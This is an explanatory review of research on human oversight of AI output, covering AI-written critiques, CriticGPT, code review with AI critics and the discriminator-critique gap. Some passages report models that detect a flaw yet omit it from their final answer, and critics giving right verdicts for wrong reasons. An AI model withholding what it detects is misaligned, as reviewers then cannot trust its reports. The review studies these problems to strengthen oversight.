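*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the published evidence on a question according to a set method. The user has to approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. Islam and colleagues had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, try the system for about 15 minutes, then asked how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 people answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19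 answered 1 or 2.

Islam and colleagues conclude that mandatory checkpoints do not guarantee verification. This is surely true of the design, because a user can get past a checkpoint by clicking to confirm. The survey is weaker evidence about what people do, because the team did not observe whether anyone checked the reports or measure how many errors the reports contained. Someone who says they trust a summary after a short trial might still check it before putting their name on a publication. Participants who identified as researchers were less likely than the others to give a high rating (30 percent against 43 percent), but with so few participants this difference could easily be chance.

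People who trusted the output more also expected the system to save them more time, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Islam and colleagues attribute this to a generally favourable attitude towards AI. A simpler possibility is that people who don't plan to check the output expect to finish sooner. If so, part of the time AI tools appear to save is time users would otherwise have spent finding errors.

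Islam and colleagues suggest making the checkpoints more demanding at the stages where an error would do the most damage. For example, the system could require users to open a cited paper or confirm a specific claim against it. They haven't tested this. It resembles the requirement to supply a test case, which may have helped the programmers in *FindTheFlaws*, because both ask reviewers to do something that is hard to do without looking at the material.

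### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematical proofs are especially hard to check, because a single gap can invalidate the whole argument and a reader may need days to find it. A proof assistant such as Lean can check the steps, but the reader still has to check that the theorem says what it is meant to say.

A valid proof can establish something other than what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone represents a company's income and costs as natural numbers and proves that income minus costs is never negative. Lean will accept the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the company makes a loss. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other. Any statement can be proved from such assumptions, so a valid proof doesn't show that the theorem's conclusion is true.

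These mistakes are easy to spot in a small example, but in research mathematics a short statement may depend on many layers of definitions, and it takes an expert to tell whether they match the usual ones. The reader also has to check that the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard ones, and Lean can list the axioms it uses on request. If the formal proof comes with a paper in ordinary English, someone has to compare the two, since the paper may claim more than the formal theorem establishes. People also have to judge whether the result is new or interesting.

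All this is different from checking a long proof line by line, and usually much less work. Someone who skips it because they trust the word "verified" is taking another shortcut.

### More output than people can read

Reviewers can't catch errors in work they don't read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the outputs become too difficult for experts. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Scalable oversight research has mostly dealt with difficulty, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no work on scaling human oversight to this volume.

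Researchers examined whether code review has kept up with the amount of code submitted to public AI software projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. Another person formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, as in 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate for these changes, and to 36 percent for changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, although the drop was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

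If people wrote the same number of comments on 183 percent more code, the comment rate would drop to about 35 percent of its old level. The figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, so the match isn't exact, but they are consistent with reviewers doing about as much as before while the amount of code nearly triples.

Comments are only a proxy for attention, however. Reviewers may comment less because AI-written code contains fewer of the small faults that used to attract comments, or because automated tools deal with those faults before a person sees them. A comment also doesn't always mean that the reviewer caught an error. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention. Public projects may also differ from work inside AI companies.

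People may also become worse at reviewing as they hand over more of their work to AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, which are all skills a reviewer needs.

Their remedy is for independent auditors to select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain the work without AI help. If those people could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. The auditors would not need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

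Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried these audits at an AI company. The audits seem a sensible way to find out whether anybody understands the work well enough to review it. But people can understand a design and still miss a bug in it, just as participants in the agent studies followed a reasonable plan and overlooked the invented price. A company that adopted the audits would still need to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

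## Showing reviewers AI-written critiques of summaries

Reviewers often miss errors because they don't think to look for them, and a critique could solve this by showing them where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first controlled test of this idea, using summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a short story or the history of a church. Contractors wrote summaries, criticised them, and judged whether other critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers then trained a language model to imitate all of this work. The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so both drew on the same knowledge. The training used only imitation, not reinforcement learning, so it did not reward critiques for persuading people.

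### The experiment

Saunders and colleagues used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. For each question they collected three summaries: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately included a flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Reviewers judged each kind of summary either alone or with critiques, and six reviewers who had not seen the passage each took one of the six resulting conditions. They had to list every flaw they could find, say how severe each one was, and rate the summary from 1 to 7, with no time limit.

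Reviewers in the assisted conditions saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by a helpfulness score, which is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to call the critique valid and helpful. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it. The model had to write critiques even when a summary was perfect, so reviewers needed to reject some of them.

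Reviewers listed about 50 percent more flaws when they were shown critiques. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's summaries, up from 54 percent, and rated the summaries 4.9 on average, down from 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but reviewers also listed more major and critical ones. The critiques had little effect on how long reviews took. An earlier trial, which also tested a shorter list of critiques, shows roughly how long that was.

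| | No critiques | Four critiques | Eight critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Flaws listed per summary | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.31 |

In the main experiment, assisted reviewers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided reviewers found flaws. Their total was only about 50% higher than that of unaided reviewers, so they must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own. This may be harmless, since they had no reason to write out a flaw the model had already listed. But some may also have searched less once they had the list.

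### Were the extra flaws real?

Reviewers who believed every critique without checking it would produce much the same results. They would list more flaws, judge more summaries to be faulty and give lower ratings, without taking much longer. The reviewers in the study edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted, which could mean either that they checked the critiques and agreed or that they accepted them without checking.

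The people who wrote the deliberately flawed summaries had recorded the flaw they planted in each one. They then read the other reviewers' lists of flaws and marked whether anyone had found the planted flaw and whether each listed flaw was valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
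| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel flaws per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

This is good evidence that reviewers didn't simply accept whatever the model wrote. Many of its critiques were bad. In ten randomly chosen examples that Saunders and colleagues printed, people marked 31 of 70 critiques as unhelpful. If reviewers had adopted every critique, the share of valid flaws would probably have been much lower than 71 percent. Still, invalid flaws increased along with valid ones, rising from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary (calculated from the table).

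The error margins are one standard error, so they are narrower than the 95 percent intervals that many papers report. If the two groups are independent, the gain of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, and the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. The increase in novel flaws, presumably ones the writers had not planted, is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

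In one published example, a summary of the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs wrongly stated that the ministry prevents offences by judges. The unaided reviewer complained about two omissions but missed this error, while the assisted reviewer adopted a critique that pointed it out. Both reviewers overlooked another mistake, a claim that the Prosecutor's Office is responsible for "protecting ordinary citizens". The writer had not planted this second error. It also appeared in the honest version of the summary, where a different reviewer noticed that the article did not support it.

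Honest summaries can therefore contain errors too, and the experiment had no set of summaries known to be sound. Without one, we can't calculate a false rejection rate or tell how much of the drop in ratings was justified. The experiment shows that critiques help people find planted flaws, but not that people became better overall at telling good summaries from bad ones.

Even with critiques, reviewers missed 55 percent of the planted flaws. The model may not have mentioned some of these flaws, and reviewers may have ignored correct critiques of others. A better critic would fix only the first problem.

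### From finding flaws to choosing the better answer

Training with human feedback usually depends on comparisons between answers, so it matters whether critiques help people choose the better one. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques made a single reviewer more accurate at these comparisons, using the judgement of five unaided reviewers as ground truth. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Critiques written by the model made reviewers faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the comparison task because it needed too much labelling.

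This result is more discouraging than the main one, although the answer key may have hidden some of the benefit. If all five unaided reviewers missed a flaw, an assisted reviewer who noticed it and chose the other summary would have been marked wrong. The success of human-written critiques suggests that showing reviewers critiques was a sound idea and that the model wasn't yet a good enough critic. In a separate test, people found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones.

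The task was also easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and treats this as an important limitation. Critiques might help more on a harder task, where reviewers have more need of help. But ten minutes is barely enough to read a long passage closely, and reviewers were told to read only as much as they needed, so the critiques may have worked largely by pointing to text they had skipped. Pointing to skipped text is useful, but it would not help a mathematician who has read every line of a proof and still can't see the gap.

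Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than smaller models did of theirs, even though flaws in the larger models' summaries were harder to find. This is encouraging because critiques will remain useful as models improve only if models get better at finding flaws as the flaws get harder to find. However, Saunders and colleagues did not claim that this was a fundamental trend, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

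### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic can help a reviewer only with flaws that it puts into words. A model might assign a high probability to "this summary is flawed" and yet fail to produce a critique that identifies the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities:

- **Generating (G)** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discriminating (D)** is the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes two and keeps the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
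- **Critiquing (C)** is the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes two, criticises each one, and a person decides which critique describes the less serious flaw. An invalid critique counts as no flaw.

The gaps are the differences between these scores:

generator-discriminator gap = D − G

generator-critique gap = C − G

discriminator-critique gap = D − C

One way to score quality is to compare the chosen answer with one of the two picked at random. Half the time they are the same answer, which counts as half a win. Someone who always chose the better answer would score 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and someone who chose at random would score 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that the discriminator chooses the better answer 80 percent of the time and the critiques lead to it 70 percent of the time. D is then 0.65 and C is 0.60, so the discriminator-critique gap is 0.05, half the difference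 in how often the choice is right.

A discriminator asked whether single answers are flawed could do well just by recognising which questions are hard. Asking it to choose between two answers to the same question prevents this.

A large discriminator-critique gap can make human ratings less reliable. If a model detects a flaw but doesn't explain it, the reviewer may approve the answer, and training will then reward that answer. Closing the gap would let the model show reviewers what is wrong with any answer it can identify as bad, but it would not expose flaws the model fails to detect.

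Saunders and colleagues measured the gap on summaries and on four artificial tasks that a computer could score.

| Task | What a critique had to identify | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | A condition that the proposed solution breaks | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
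| Alphabetising words | A missing or extra word, or two in the wrong order | Negative |
| Reading comprehension | A wrong answer and the correct one | Negative |

A model that can name an error should also be able to tell that there is one, so a negative gap probably means that critiques get outside help. In the addition task, the model can suggest that a particular digit is wrong without being at all confident, and the computer then checks whether it is. The discriminator has to judge the whole sum without such a check. People provide the same help when they confirm or reject a critique of a summary, so the advantage is real for a system that includes a reviewer. But because of this help, a negative gap doesn't show that the model explains everything it detects.

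On summaries, larger models were better at both discriminating and critiquing, but their critiquing stayed about as far behind their discriminating. On most of the artificial tasks, this gap may have shrunk as models grew, though it widened on reading comprehension.

The researchers tested whether the model could explain more if given more attempts, either by picking the critique with the highest helpfulness score out of eight or by showing all eight to a person. Both methods did better than a single critique, and showing all eight did best, but neither seemed to match the discriminator. They found the same pattern when the model had to choose between an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. Its direct estimate of whether a summary was flawed was more accurate than the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques it wrote.

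The model may rate an answer as flawed without being able to identify the flaw, just as people can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what. A discriminator can also use clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style that tends to accompany poor work. In either case, the model may have no better critique to give. A team with a critic model could still use these ratings by sending an answer to a second reviewer when the model rates it as probably flawed but offers no convincing critique.

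### What newer models do

Researchers have since studied related gaps in newer models, mostly by checking whether a correct verdict comes with a correct reason. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for rating a critique as good whenever its verdict was right, which would hide cases where the reason was wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, examined models that criticise two responses and pick the better one. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match those in a human-written critique. When the models picked the right response, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed by this standard 26 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34 percent. In one illustration, a model correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution because it was better structured, but called both accounts factually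 correct. The human critic had preferred it because the other account contained errors.

These percentages do not directly measure the discriminator-critique gap. A critique that identifies a real flaw the human critic missed would count as flawed. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. Suppose a model explains every flaw it detects and guesses at random when it detects none. If it picks the right response 79 percent of the time, it guesses wrongly in 21 percent of cases and should guess correctly in another 21 percent. About 27 percent of its correct verdicts (21/79) would then lack a good reason, even though it explained every flaw it detected. The best-of-two method largely avoids this problem if ties are broken at random, because the critique-based choice is then also a guess when neither critique finds a flaw.

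*Beyond True or False* (2026) describes a function that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled as vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. The fault was in a call to `strncpy`, which could read past the end of a piece of memory. The model instead flagged a call to `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` call as "good practice", so a developer who followed its explanation would probably fix the wrong line.

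Asking models for more explanation can make their judgments less accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on pairs of correct and buggy programs and found that the models often rejected correct programs. They misjudged programs more often when the prompts also asked for reasons and corrections.

A correct verdict with a bad reason may also mean that the model never understood the flaw. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models looking for security vulnerabilities made reasoning errors almost equally often whether their verdicts were right or wrong. They also flagged safe functions that merely resembled vulnerable ones. This looks more like pattern matching than knowledge missing from the models' explanations.

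Other experiments do find models detecting a problem and leaving it out of their answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models (21 percent), the model identified a faulty premise in its written reasoning but did not mention it in the final answer. The user could have learned of the flaw from the reasoning, and a direct request for a critique might also have revealed it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a less visible version, in which models reached the right answer despite mistakes that researchers had inserted into their reasoning, without ever mentioning the mistakes.

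Some of this information can be read from inside a model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to detect inserted errors. The probe scored above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's stated confidence was a poor guide. But the probe could not predict whether an error would affect the final answer. It may also have detected something unnatural about the inserted text, in which case it would do worse on a model's own mistakes. Even with a reliable probe, a reviewer would know only that something was wrong and would still have to find the error.

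Newer models can also be worse at locating errors than at solving the same problems. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports this for models checking students' mathematics, whose scores at locating errors remained low even when they could see a correct solution. A model that produces good answers may therefore be a poor critic, so a team should test it on the kind of criticism the team needs.

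Several groups are trying to train better critics. Wang and colleagues give a model a reward for the right verdict and a bonus if its critique resembles a person's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the rewards for the verdict and the reasons, so a correct verdict with bad reasons gets little reward. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to give feedback that leads to a correct revision.

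Comparing AI-written critiques with human ones gives the AI credit for finding flaws that people already find, but not for explaining a flaw that the human critic overlooked. The revision method avoids this problem on tasks with a known correct answer, as in mathematics, but most summaries don't have one.

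## Reviewing code with a trained critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human-written critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a stronger critic for code. They chose code partly because checking whether a reported bug is real is easier than judging whether a complaint about an open-ended conversation is fair.

### Training on planted bugs

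Ratings of critiques are of little use if the raters don't know what a good critique should mention, and people often miss bugs themselves. McAleese and colleagues' solution was tampering, their name for having contractors put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor edits subtle bugs into an answer and writes a description of each one.
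2. The contractor runs an existing AI critic on the altered code three times, to check that it misses each bug at least once.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the critic so that its critiques get higher scores from the reward model.

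The check in step 2 mainly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each try, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three tries is 1 − p³. So about half of the bugs that it catches 80 percent of the time would pass the check. The researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves.

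Contractors agreed much less on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints than on whether it found the planted bug. CriticGPT therefore probably got a clearer training signal for finding bugs than for not inventing them. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although only GPT-4 evaluated them, in place of the human raters.

### Searching for a longer critique

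After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT's critiques contained few false claims, but on natural bugs they could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers made up for this with a search method they call Force Sampling Beam Search.

Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a passage of the code. The search forces the model to start a quotation, so it has to find something to comment on, and samples four versions of what comes next. The reward model picks the best two. The search then forces another quotation in each of those two and samples four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques, and again keeps the best two. It does this for four rounds in all. The first round produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each:

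4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28

From these 28, the search returns the critique with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

where m is a number that the researchers choose. Suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has 0.4. The shorter critique wins if 1.0 + 2m is greater than 0.4 + 5m, which means that m is below 0.2. With a larger m, the search returns the longer critique even though the reward model rates it lower. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave two, three, four and five comments on average, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results.

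### People, the critic, and both together

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular Python libraries, and lastly because some of the bugs were hard. They also say some people could surely beat the models. The result applies to the contractors OpenAI was paying to produce training data and doesn't show how the best available programmers would do.

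Contractors had picked bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which put the models at a disadvantage against people, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind, which helped it. The comparison between the contractors and ordinary ChatGPT is more convincing because ChatGPT had no special training as a critic. It also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did.

The researchers also used natural bugs, taken from answers where an earlier contractor had given a low rating and pointed out a clear problem. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code.

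| Critiques compared, on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 63% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 63% |

These preferences reflect style and general usefulness as well as accuracy. People had already caught all the natural bugs, so the table doesn't measure how well the critic does on errors that people overlook. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80 percent of the time.

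In the combined condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer hallucinated bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. So the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments. This helped because no setting of the search produced a critic that was as comprehensive with so few false claims.

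In a side experiment, critics found bugs that a classifier missed. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise code that contractors had tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. This result bears on whether a critic can explain everything that a model detects. Saunders and colleagues had found that critics lagged behind such classifiers on summaries, but here the classifier's score did not set an upper limit on what critiques could contain.

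### Catching more and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues found this throughout their project. They also found that models that hallucinated bugs more often tended to catch more real ones.

CriticGPT's full review of the `/safedir` program, for example, included a correct warning about similarly named directories, but also a comment that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Read-only access is safer, and nobody had asked for write access. A reviewer who knows Python will dismiss the comment in seconds, but one who doesn't may spend time on it or even make the program less safe by acting on it.

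McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by changing m, but they didn't know which balance was best for people rating training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

OpenAI later published a rule for deciding whether a comment is worth showing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, define its expected value as

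pS − V − (1 − p)F

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. The value is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would otherwise waste two hours, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right (30/140). If the bug is a security hole that would waste 50 hours, a 1 percent chance is enough. If the bug would waste only five minutes, the comment isn't worth showing even when it is certainly right, because checking it takes 10.

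This is why Trębacz and colleagues want different critics for different jobs. It is acceptable for automated checks used while training a coding model to be over-sensitive, since no person has to read their false alarms. A critic that comments on developers' work should mostly be right, because developers will stop using one that wastes their time. The rule treats each comment separately, though, so it doesn't account for the chance that a reviewer who has just rejected five false alarms may not check the sixth comment properly.

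### Flaws in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of the examples were not about code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6 percent of the answers that the first had called flawless.

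The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding flaws. The 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, reviewers with critiques found problems in 6 percent of the whole set, the same percentage as unaided reviewers. If it reported problems in half, they found problems in 12 percent. We can't tell how much the critiques helped without knowing the share of answers in which the critic reported a problem.

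The critiques may also have led some contractors to lower their ratings wrongly, and the exercise had no answer key to check for this. The result does support using a critic to choose which approved answers to review again. A reviewer with time for 100 answers would probably find more problems by starting with those the critic flagged, especially as the researchers found that critiques with high reward scores were more likely to be right.

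### What the CriticGPT experiments leave open

Nearly all these results are about the quality of critiques. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that scored people's verdicts instead. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference.

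The critic was an early version without the search. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it was also at a disadvantage, because they had to generate many solutions to each problem to find suitable pairs but allowed the critic only one critique per solution. A better critic might well have helped. Still, this was their most direct test of whether critiques help people tell right code from wrong, and it gives no good evidence that they do.

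The code was also short, with answers in the training data averaging fewer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The critic couldn't look at other files. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that arise when many lines interact, which are common in large programs and hard to explain in a comment attached to one passage.

Finally, they didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model. CriticGPT was meant to improve the ratings used in RLHF, so the obvious experiment is to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would give better training data. They note that this assumption could fail because contractors who all read the same critic might come to miss the same problems it does, and collecting more ratings would not correct this.

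### Whether developers look beyond the AI's comments

The contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own. There may have been little left to find, or a ready-made list may discourage people from searching. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers (28 working professionals and one former professional).

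The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted a total of 48 issues. Most of these made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a quarter to a third made it behave wrongly. Each developer worked on up to three programs under different conditions: with no AI review, with a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the last kind themselves but told developers it was automatic. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition.

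| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied to the developer | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues that the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review submitted more issues overall, but they found no more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two other developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, such as a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

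ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42 percent of the planted issues on average. A developer who kept those and caught half of the rest would have reported about 71 percent. The actual figure was 50 percent, which suggests that people searched less once they had a list. The issues ChatGPT missed were probably also harder for people to find, which may explain some of the shortfall.

The study is too small to show whether ChatGPT's review helps or hurts. In the study's statistical model, the review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving those odds to doubling them. A reviewer who finds half the issues unaided could therefore find anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of them with ChatGPT's review.

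Developers also became more alike. Across all the reviews, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371, although each individual review covered about as many lines as before. This matters to a team that assigns two reviewers to important changes. Two people who each catch half the issues independently will catch three-quarters between them, but if both start from the same AI review, the second adds much less. (Comments are only a rough guide to attention, however.)

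Developers given the complete review kept practically all of its comments, which shows that they will accept good comments. It doesn't show that they can recognise bad ones, because the researchers included none. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code, and they spent longer on average than those with no AI review, although the differences in time were not statistically significant.

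Tufano and colleagues recommend that people write their own review first and read the AI's afterwards. This would keep their reviews independent, and it would add little time if AI reviews don't save time anyway. However, they didn't test this order.

GPT-4 is also a weak critic by current standards, and researchers have not repeated the experiment often enough with newer critics. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code with and without a label saying a language model had written it. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately did not score whether anyone found them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists as future work controlled studies of whether developers defer too readily to AI.

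### A critic in daily use at OpenAI

Evidence from workplaces is more recent but less controlled. Trębacz and colleagues say CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use, and describe the critic that OpenAI later built into Codex, its coding agent. The new critic can read the whole codebase and run programs. By December 2025, it was checking every pull request (a proposed change that other developers can review before it goes into the shared code) at OpenAI.

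GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the codebase and could run code than when it saw only the change itself. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Changing m gives up some accuracy to catch more bugs, whereas better information can improve both.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, developers change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the critic's comments, and over 80 percent of reactions to comments are positive. These figures show that people find the critic useful. They are weaker evidence of its accuracy, because developers may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment, or ignore a correct comment because they are busy. They also don't measure how many bugs the critic misses. The team reports that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, which would be better evidence, but gives no numbers.

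Confirming a comment can be much harder in a large codebase than in a short program. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the critic, and that they still struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She had the same trouble with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong and discovered it was right only "after really going deep for one hour". A reviewer with ten minutes would have rejected those comments. It's still reasonable to hope that people can confirm problems they couldn't have found themselves, but doing so may take an hour and detailed knowledge of the project.

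The same model also writes much of the code it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues found that developers acted on 46 percent of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent on human-written ones. It also did consistently better on human-written code when tested on issues that an earlier critic had found and people had confirmed. They conclude that the critic remains similarly effective on both. That seems fair for now, but it is worrying that the critic did worse on Codex's code in both comparisons. The second test also would not reveal a blind spot shared by the writer and the critic, because it used only issues that a critic had already found.

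OpenAI also reports over-reliance on the critic. Trębacz said that people had begun to treat its approval as a sign that code was safe to release. The company monitors how often problems get through, and she said this was not yet a prominent issue.

### What happens when the amount of code doubles

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study had time to review each program properly. Developers at work may treat an AI review as a reason not to review the code properly themselves. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

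The company reached its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the researchers' main estimate is that it raises an individual developer's pull requests by about 46 percent. Total pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only by half.

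| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, so the number that no person reviewed grew faster than the percentage did. If the shares in the table refer to the same periods, that number rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people weren't reviewing less in total. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each approval tended to cover more code.

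He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A bug that nobody has noticed leads to no fix, and the study did not cover outages or how hard the code has become to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, according to their model, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

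The decline in human review affected all code, including code people wrote themselves. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the rest to get a human review, attracted about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

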